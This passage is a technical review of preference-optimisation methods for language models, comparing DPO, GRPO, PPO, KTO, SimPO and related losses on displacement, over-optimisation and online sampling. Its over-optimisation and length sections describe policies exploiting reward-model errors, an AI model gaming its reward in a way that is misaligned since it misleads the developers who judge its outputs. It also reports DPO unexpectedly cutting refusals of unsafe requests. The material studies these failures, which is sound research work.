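Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with many methods in a single code base. The worst failure came from a reinforcement learning method, a GRPO variant called CISPO, which cut the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K from 19.6% to 0.15%. Every offline method improved that model's accuracy. DPO runs can fail too, as one did in Xu and colleagues' tests, where the resulting model scored 0% on competitive programming.

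Reinforcement learning wasn't always noisier. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with each of several methods, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.57 points for another GRPO variant, 0.61 for DPO and 1.77 for KTO. At 3 billion parameters, DPO's rose to 2.01, which Li takes as a sign that instability depends on scale. But that figure comes from only two runs, and scores at this size mostly reflected whether the model wrote its answer in the expected format. Li also found that a fault in how the seed was passed to PyTorch's data sampler had made runs with different seeds identical. Other studies with the same fault would report too little variation.

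### How a preferred response loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so very different policies can have the same loss. The first row of the table shows the well-trained pair from the earlier example. In the second row, both log-ratios are 10 lower. Beta is 0.1 in both rows.

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, other | Margin | Loss | Preferred response, relative to the reference model |
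|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | 148 times as likely |
| −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 | 1/148 as likely |

Any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses. Suppose the reference model writes the preferred response 20% of the time and the rejected one 10%. With the log-ratios in the second row, the preferred response drops to 0.13% and the rejected one to almost zero, so nearly 30% of the probability moves to responses that nobody labelled. Researchers call the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement".

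It can be harmless, for instance if the probability goes to paraphrases of the preferred response. Some fall is even expected, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio over such samples is

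$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy moves. If the reference model gives two responses 50% each and the policy shifts to 80% and 20%, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. In their experiments, win rates rose at first while the preferred responses lost probability, and fell only later.

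Lowering the probability of a correct response does more harm in mathematics than in tasks with many acceptable responses. Few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so most of the lost probability will go to wrong answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

### When training on "No" produces "Yes"

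Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, looked for the simplest case in which displacement does harm. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with a single token saying whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on one prompt and one pair of replies in each run. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred reply's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

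| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred reply | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
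| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

When the two replies had opposite meanings, the displaced probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space in front, but when they had similar meanings, much of it could go to the opposite answer. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many pairs or tokens, or the fine-tuning stage. Those factors may contribute, but training on one pair of single-token replies is enough to cause it. Displacement also occurred without the fine-tuning stage, and with IPO in place of DPO.

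The cause lies in how a model represents words. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and it stores another list $W_z$ for every token $z$. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a pair of single tokens, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes every token's score by

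$$\eta\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

Here is an invented example with two numbers per token, the first of which measures how negative the word is. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points away from negative answers, because "Never" is the more negative of the two. With a step of size 1, the score of "No" falls by 2, that of "Never" falls by 4 and that of "Yes" rises by 2. If they start at 85%, 10% and 5%, "No" ends at 24%, "Never" at 0.4% and "Yes" at 76%. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 8.5 to 63, so DPO's loss has improved. (Real training changes the token vectors as well, which this example ignores.)

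For longer responses, the hidden embeddings along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar two responses are to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. A high score means that lowering the probability of the rejected response is likely to lower that of the preferred one too. To check this, the researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. For every model, the preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits separating the two texts, a predictor suggested in earlier work, didn't predict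 displacement.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same researchers then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being trained and labelled the refusal as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on test prompts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops, since the training aimed only at refusal, and neither can a mismatch between the data and the starting model, since the models had written the responses themselves.

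In over 70% of the preference pairs, both responses were refusals, which resembles the case of "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by a length-adjusted CHES score and kept only the lowest 5%. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but produced smaller gains. Training on a more varied set of human-labelled responses caused no displacement.

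The filter discards 95% of the data. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when more was kept. A less wasteful rule would be to drop pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, since these tend to have high scores. In Xu and colleagues' safety test, dropping such pairs made DPO's answers much safer, though less helpful. Few datasets contain so many near-identical pairs, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

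There are other causes besides similar pairs. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect" found by Ren and Sutherland, in which pushing down rejected responses concentrates probability on whichever token was already the most likely at each position. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this effect in Pythia-410M, where the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a training step on one pair worked as intended, but steps on many pairs affected related responses in other pairs and could work against each other.

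### Displacement in reinforcement learning

GRPO also lowers the probability of responses that score below their group's average. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested how this affects the correct ones. They sampled eight answers to each mathematical question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, made a single GRPO update per question and measured how the probability of the right answers changed. For some questions it hardly rose, and for a significant share of them in one 1.5-billion-parameter model it fell. The wrong answers to these questions were often nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format, so GRPO was penalising many of the same reasoning steps that it was rewarding in the right answers.

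Removing the penalty on wrong answers let the right answers gain much more probability, but average benchmark performance dropped by 1.3%, so wrong answers are evidently useful to learn from. Deng and colleagues got better results by reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most held down the probability of correct answers. This effect can be worse over long tasks. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links it to the collapse of training in search agents that use tools.

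These experiments used GRPO, but PPO also lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages, so it probably shares the problem to some degree. GRPO and PPO both have a safeguard that offline DPO lacks, because a bad response that gains probability soon appears in a new batch and gets a low score.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

PPO certainly suffers from over-optimisation, because the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human labellers. They trained a second reward model on its labels and optimised policies against that one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed

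$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the second reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and has vanished by the time $d$ is 2.7 times as large.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of beta for each. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs were at their best after a quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. (Part of IPO's advantage may come from the scale of beta, since the same value restrains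 IPO more than DPO.)

Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the results support a rise and then a fall in win rate more than they support this particular formula. They also make it likely that the late dip in the original DPO paper's dialogue test was due to over-optimisation, a question the paper left open.

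Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a discernible relationship with the win rate, so developers can only tell when to stop training by judging the responses themselves. Rafailov and colleagues blame sparse data, which leaves the probability of most responses unconstrained. When they trained a small network on a single preference between two short sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. PPO and DPO therefore share this failure for partly different reasons, since PPO exploits a reward model's errors, whereas DPO can drift to responses on which it has no feedback.

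### Longer answers and SimPO

Over-optimisation often shows up as longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and others in which DPO's responses kept getting longer throughout training, even after the win rate had stopped improving. Labellers often favour longer responses, and DPO amplifies that tendency. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response alone predicted its log-ratio far better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. Correcting for length in the loss changed the trade-off between drift and win rate, but didn't stop the over-optimisation. A drift towards longer responses is also a known side effect of RLHF.

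Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, build the correction into the reward. They drop the reference model and score a response by its average log-probability per token, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Averaging the log-probability over tokens matters because every extra token lowers the total. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −69 and one of 200 tokens has −139, though both average −0.69. If the longer one is preferred, training with a loss based on totals has to overcome a gap of 69 unrelated to quality, and can do so by making long responses more probable in general. The margin $\gamma$ requires the preferred response to outscore the other by a minimum amount.

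Meng and colleagues argue that the average log-probability is also closer to what guides a model when it generates text. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

A Mistral-7B model trained with SimPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO. SimPO shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers by 4% and DPO shortened them by 3%, so DPO doesn't always make answers longer. But SimPO lengthened Gemma-2-9B's answers by 17%, so the SimPO paper's claim of "minimal length exploitation" is slightly overstated.

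SimPO has no KL penalty, so it depends on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting. It also needs suitable settings, and Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 and a margin of 0.5 to 1.5. In Li's tests on GSM8K, SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it was the best method, with 85.8%. Li lists a beta of only 0.1, with a margin of 0.5. At those values, the preferred response's tokens must be on average 148 times as probable as the other's to reach the margin, compared with 1.28 times for the same margin when beta is 2. The poor result at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore be due more to the settings than to SimPO itself.

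### KTO's learning rate

KTO depends on its learning rate more than on any other setting, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues. The best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, because KTO's rewards tend to be smaller. For models with 8 billion parameters, they recommend $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times DPO's default. Using the same rate for both methods is therefore likely to make a comparison unfair to one of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly used DPO's default in their comparisons, which, if anything, made KTO's results worse.

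If the learning rate is too high, good and bad examples both lose probability, when ideally only the bad ones should. This is displacement again, though it does affect KTO's loss. In the earlier example with log-ratios of +5 and −15, KTO's losses on the two responses add up to 0.580. Lowering both log-ratios by 10 raises the total to 0.731, whereas DPO's loss would stay the same. The higher loss should discourage displacement, but the responses share the model's weights, so large steps can still lower the probability of both. Razin and colleagues left KTO for later work, so how it would perform on near-identical refusals is unknown.

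Beta matters less. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the GSM8K score of Zephyr-β-SFT from 53.5 to 54.0, while raising it to 0.5 reduced the score to 45.0. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a beta below 0.1 if the model has already had SFT on the same data, and up to 0.5 if it is already very capable. KTO also needs at least two examples at a time to estimate its reference point. PPO has many more settings to get wrong, as the tests of its batch size and advantage normalisation showed.

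KTO is more stable than DPO when developers skip supervised fine-tuning. Without it, models trained with KTO kept their responses at about the same length, whereas those trained with DPO gave much longer responses and invented entire conversations.

### Anchors and other remedies

The simplest way to prevent displacement is to add an SFT term that rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* finds that the fall in the preferred response's probability largely disappears with such a term, but doesn't test whether the fall would have occurred without one. Other methods change the penalty for drift. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL divergence that would rule out displacement.

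Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine an SFT-style anchor with a floor under the rejected response. Rejected responses often contain good grammar and sound reasoning, so pushing their tokens towards zero can damage the model's fluency. For each rejected token, SLIME adds a penalty proportional to

$$\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{-\log\pi_\theta(t) - 1.25}\big)\Big]^{2.5},$$

where $\pi_\theta(t)$ is the token's probability. At a probability of 50% this comes to 0.14, and at 1% it comes to 21. A third term separates the two responses and switches off once the gap between their average log-probabilities reaches 1.5. SLIME has no reference model.

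Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard scores are win rates in per cent on a set of 500 difficult technical requests, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Model and test | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
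| Qwen3 4B, Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME clearly beat DPO on MT-Bench, though that benchmark has only 80 questions. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher on Llama and SLIME scored higher on the other two models, but the margins of error overlapped in all three cases. Most of SLIME's gain came from the anchor. Without it, Gemma's MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's. SimPO's collapse to 0.7 shows how badly a method with no anchor can fail, though its margin of 0.2 was again outside the recommended range. SLIME also adds seven settings, a drawback in a method meant to make training more stable.

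Large gains in this literature can come from fixing a baseline that failed to train properly. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), a correction that lowers the probability of the rejected response while preserving that of the preferred one raised Mistral-7B's average score after DPO from 24.3 to 36.4. But plain DPO had scored close to chance on ARC (22.7%, with mostly four options per question) and MMLU-Pro (11.7%, with up to ten). SimPO averaged 36.4 with or without the correction, and plain DPO didn't collapse on the second model tested.

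Li's largest experiment compared ordinary DPO with 19 alternatives, including IPO, KTO and several designed to make training more robust, using five runs per method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None did significantly better than DPO on GSM8K after a correction for the number of comparisons. The best, ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, was 4.1 points ahead. With so few runs per method, the test could easily have missed smaller gains, and a variant might prevent displacement without improving arithmetic. Still, developers have little reason to expect a new loss to help much on such a task.

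### Repeated rounds of DPO

In iterative DPO, the latest policy usually becomes the reference model for the next round, so the penalty limits only how far the policy moves in each round. If a response's log-ratio rises by 5 in each of three rounds, it reaches 15 relative to the original model, but the penalty in each round applies only to that round's rise of 5.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested how this interacts with wrong labels. They ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B with prompts from a public dialogue dataset. After each round, they used a reward model to label new responses, then swapped a share of the labels at random. The table shows the win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

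| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Every round of training improved the model when the labels were clean. When 10% of the labels were swapped, the third round reversed part of the second round's gain. On prompts from another dataset, the third round lowered the win rate from 57.4% to 51.1%, which was below its level after the first round. Swapping 10% of labels is mild compared with how often human labellers disagree. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed about 27% of the time, although disagreement isn't the same as error.

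The last column shows Fu and Xue's remedy. Their reference model is a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, with the weights learned from preference pairs, so the earlier policies again partly restrain training. This helped even when the labels were clean, so noise can't be the only problem with using the latest policy as the reference. With 10% of labels swapped, a plain average reached 63.7% in the third round, which was worse than using learned weights but better than not averaging.

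PPO usually keeps its reference model frozen, so its penalty reflects the policy's total drift from that model. Developers lose this protection if they let the reference model follow the policy, as Xu and colleagues did for programming. The policy can still learn to exploit a flawed reward model during long training. Repeated DPO can also work well when the labels are reliable, as it did in Xu and colleagues' safety test.

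## Does sampling from the current model explain the gap?

RLHF differs from offline DPO in its loss, its separate reward model and its use of fresh samples from the policy. When PPO beats DPO, any of the three could be the reason. In the first half of 2024, researchers asked which one matters, and later experiments have varied them separately.

### The same loss on old and new samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "golden" preference model, here with 11 billion parameters, replaced human judges. It relabelled four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena votes, and conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. The researchers also used the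 pairs to train a second preference model, which labelled new responses throughout the online policies' training. Both kinds of policy had 770 million parameters.

The online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and they generally won more often when they had drifted equally far from the SFT model. Their lead was clear on summaries and helpfulness and smaller on the other two datasets. If anything, the tuning favoured offline training, because the team tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for it but only one group of settings for online training.

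Online training also uses a wider variety of responses. To test whether this variety explained the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run. The shuffled pairs contained the same responses and labels, but the offline policy still did much worse than the online policy on three of the four datasets, and came close on the fourth, the Chatbot Arena votes. So it helped to train on each response at roughly the stage when the policy would have generated it. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that samples can be a little out of date without hurting performance.

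Response quality didn't explain the gap either. An offline policy trained on pairs of responses from a finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, improved only slightly on the SFT model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts.

Two results qualify this. When the researchers replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better response of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so timing seems to matter mainly for losses that also make the worse responses less likely. The disadvantage of shuffled data also shrank on two of three tasks as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and ordinary offline data narrowed too, but more slowly. These are small, old models, and the gap may be larger or smaller in current ones.

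### What the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason to expect a gap. Suppose the training responses come from the reference model, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which a policy can raise any response's probability:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The guarantee for DPO needs a limit on $C$ that holds for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. For RLHF, the limit need only hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In both cases, the policy falls short of the best possible score on RLHF's objective by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses.

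RLHF has an easier condition to meet because of its KL penalty. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the RLHF policy's KL divergence can't exceed $2R/\beta$, which is 20 when scores lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO's implicit reward isn't bounded in this way.

Their counterexample resembles Xu and colleagues' three-response example but gives DPO only a tiny error. The reference model never writes response 3. DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both responses 1 and 2. With beta at 0.1, each of them has $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The missing 9.5% goes to response 3, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. An error of 0.1 would move 63% of the probability to response 3.

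The example again depends on a probability of zero, which real models never assign. Global coverage therefore technically holds for them, but its constant $C$ is too large to be useful. With $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one has a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, which makes $C$ at least $10^{470}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for RLHF can also be exponentially large. I therefore read the theorems as a reason to prefer fresh samples, not as a prediction of how much they help. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that DPO has exactly one optimum if every response has some chance of appearing in the data, though that optimum generally has no explicit formula.

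Song and colleagues also built hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which tests part of the explanation. It trains on the same fixed pairs as DPO but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. On Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs, HyPO raised the win rate over DPO's from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The policies also drifted less, with the KL divergence falling from 45 to 27 and from 69 to 49. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. Fresh samples thus helped a little even without scores, though HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below published ones for PPO.

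### Online and semi-online DPO

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo, Zhang and colleagues have the current policy write two responses at each training step. Another language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the IPO and SLiC losses can be used in the same loop. Guo and colleagues report that their approach outperformed both offline methods and RLHF in human evaluations on several tasks. This result counts against the idea that RLHF's advantage comes from its loss. But the labelling model also supplies new judgements throughout training, so fresh samples may not fully explain the improvement.

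Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used the same source of feedback across runs. Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with one copy of the model generating responses and a second copy training on them. The DPO runs differed in how often the team updated the first copy to match the second: never in offline DPO, after every step in online DPO, and every 5, 10 or 100 steps in what they call semi-online DPO. GRPO used fresh responses at every step.

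The experiments used two kinds of task. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair combined a randomly chosen correct answer with an incorrect one. For open-ended requests, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and each pair combined the best with the worst. The table gives percentage accuracy on the two mathematics tests and scores assigned by GPT-4o on the other two, with AlpacaEval scores adjusted for length.

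| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

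Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 but less than a quarter of it on AlpacaEval. Changing the loss made much less difference, with online DPO slightly ahead of GRPO on three tests and behind on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and adding GRPO's loss to DPO's, but neither had much effect. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) similarly adds a DPO-style term to GRPO.

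The samples didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model. In mathematics, updating the model that generates the responses every 100 training steps worked as well as updating it every step, although the same interval made training unstable on open-ended requests. Using slightly older samples lets a developer generate the next responses while still training on the last ones, as *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes.

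Training on fresh samples also reinforces whatever earns a high reward. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on both kinds of task gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Responses to open-ended requests grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so some of the gain may reflect that bias despite the adjustment for length. The study used only one starting model. Some of the DPO runs also updated the reference model during training, so they differed from offline DPO in both the sampling and the reference model.

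### Why GRPO and online DPO behave alike

The similar scores have a mathematical explanation. Suppose GRPO samples $K$ answers to a question, of which $m$ are right and $n$ are wrong, and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{m/n}$. With two right answers out of eight, these are +1.73 and −0.58. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and adjustments for length, the update is

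$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-}\big),$$

where $\bar g_{+}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers and $\bar g_{-}$ the average over the wrong ones. This is the same as comparing every right answer with every wrong one and averaging the results. DPO's update for a pair also moves the policy along the gradient of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states this as a theorem: for each pair, the two methods differ only by a positive weight.

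However, GRPO gives every pair in a group the same weight, which is largest when half the answers are right, while DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns to rank it correctly. The two methods can therefore produce different updates overall, even when they agree on the direction for each pair. The theorem also takes the pairs as given, so it doesn't show that offline DPO is equivalent to GRPO.

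Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, tested the connection between GRPO and DPO by cutting GRPO's group to two answers. If both are right or both wrong, the policy learns nothing from them. Otherwise the advantages are +1 and −1, and the method is close to online DPO. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time, although many people had assumed that GRPO needs large groups to estimate the average reward accurately. Wu and colleagues argue that subtracting the gradient for a wrong answer from the gradient for a right one cancels some of the random variation, because both answers respond to the same question, come from the same model and share much of their text.

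Small groups do give relatively less weight to rare successes than large groups. For a question the policy answers correctly 10% of the time, a right answer has an average advantage of 0.9 in groups of two and about 3 in very large groups. At a success rate of 50%, the figures are 0.5 and 1.

### Humanline's psychological explanation

*Humanline* (Liu et al., 2025) attributes the online advantage to the way people perceive probability. KTO took its value function from prospect theory but left out the weighting function, which *Humanline* restores.

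In prospect theory, people distort the probability $a$ of doing at least as well as a given outcome:

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains, a 1% chance feels like 5.5% and a 50% chance like 42%. The weight of a gain is the perceived chance of winning at least that much minus the perceived chance of winning more. People overweight extreme outcomes at the expense of moderate ones. In Liu and colleagues' example, a gamble pays $50 with a probability of 60% and $100 with a probability of 20%, so the chance of winning at least $50 is 80%. If a person perceives the 80% chance correctly but the 20% chance as 30%, the $100 prize gets a weight of 30% instead of 20%, and the $50 prize gets 50% instead of 60%.

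The argument then runs in three steps:

1. Readers distort the probabilities of a model's responses in the same way, with the log-ratio as the outcome. To maximise value as people perceive it, developers should sample responses according to these perceived probabilities. Samples from the current policy come closer to them than responses from another model do, so online training works better.
2. Developers can imitate the perceived distribution by sampling tokens from the reference model and randomly rejecting some of them, depending on the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities.
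3. In a limit where the randomness disappears, this rule keeps the tokens whose ratio lies within a fixed band, as clipping does in PPO and GRPO.

The first step assumes the curves instead of measuring what readers perceive. The second treats every response as the most extreme outcome, although for a typical response about half of the policy's other samples have higher log-ratios. The third step has the most serious problem, because $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 for people, but the proof removes the randomness by letting the corresponding parameter grow without limit. The resulting clipping rule no longer depends on the human curve. The theorem connects clipping to a broad family of sampling rules, but it doesn't show that clipping mimics human perception.

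### What Humanline changes, and what happened

The recipe makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every $k$ steps, the program copies the policy's weights into the reference model just before updating the policy, so with $k$ at 1 the reference model is always one step behind. It also clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. (GRPO then applies its own, usually tighter, clipping as well.)

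Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. A separate copy of the starting model generated the offline responses, while the current policy generated a new batch of online responses about every 32 steps. The same reward model labelled both sets. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Method and measure | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
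|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, adjusted for length | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| KTO, adjusted for length | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| GRPO, adjusted for length | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| DPO, unadjusted | 16.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| KTO, unadjusted | 14.1 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| GRPO, unadjusted | 12.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 21.6 |

On length-adjusted win rates, online training won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as offline training, and Humanline closed the gap without new data. On unadjusted win rates, Humanline closed most of the gap for GRPO, a little over half for DPO and about a tenth for KTO.

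With Humanline, old samples can work as well as new ones, but only if the starting model already assigns them fairly high probability. The quarter of the data with the lowest average log-probability per token, equivalent to a typical token probability of about 36% to 70%, produced significantly worse results than the rest. The choice of data also mattered in a test with the larger Gemma 2 27B. Offline DPO with Humanline had an adjusted win rate of 67.5% with responses from Gemma 2 9B, compared with 66.5% for online DPO, but only 56.3% with responses from Llama 3 8B. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data work best when they are close to the starting policy.

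The recipe also worked in mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO did significantly worse when the researchers collected new answers only every 64 steps. With Humanline, it answered 59.3% of test questions correctly, the same as the fully online version. Updating the reference model at every step made this training collapse, so the researchers updated it every 12 to 24 steps.

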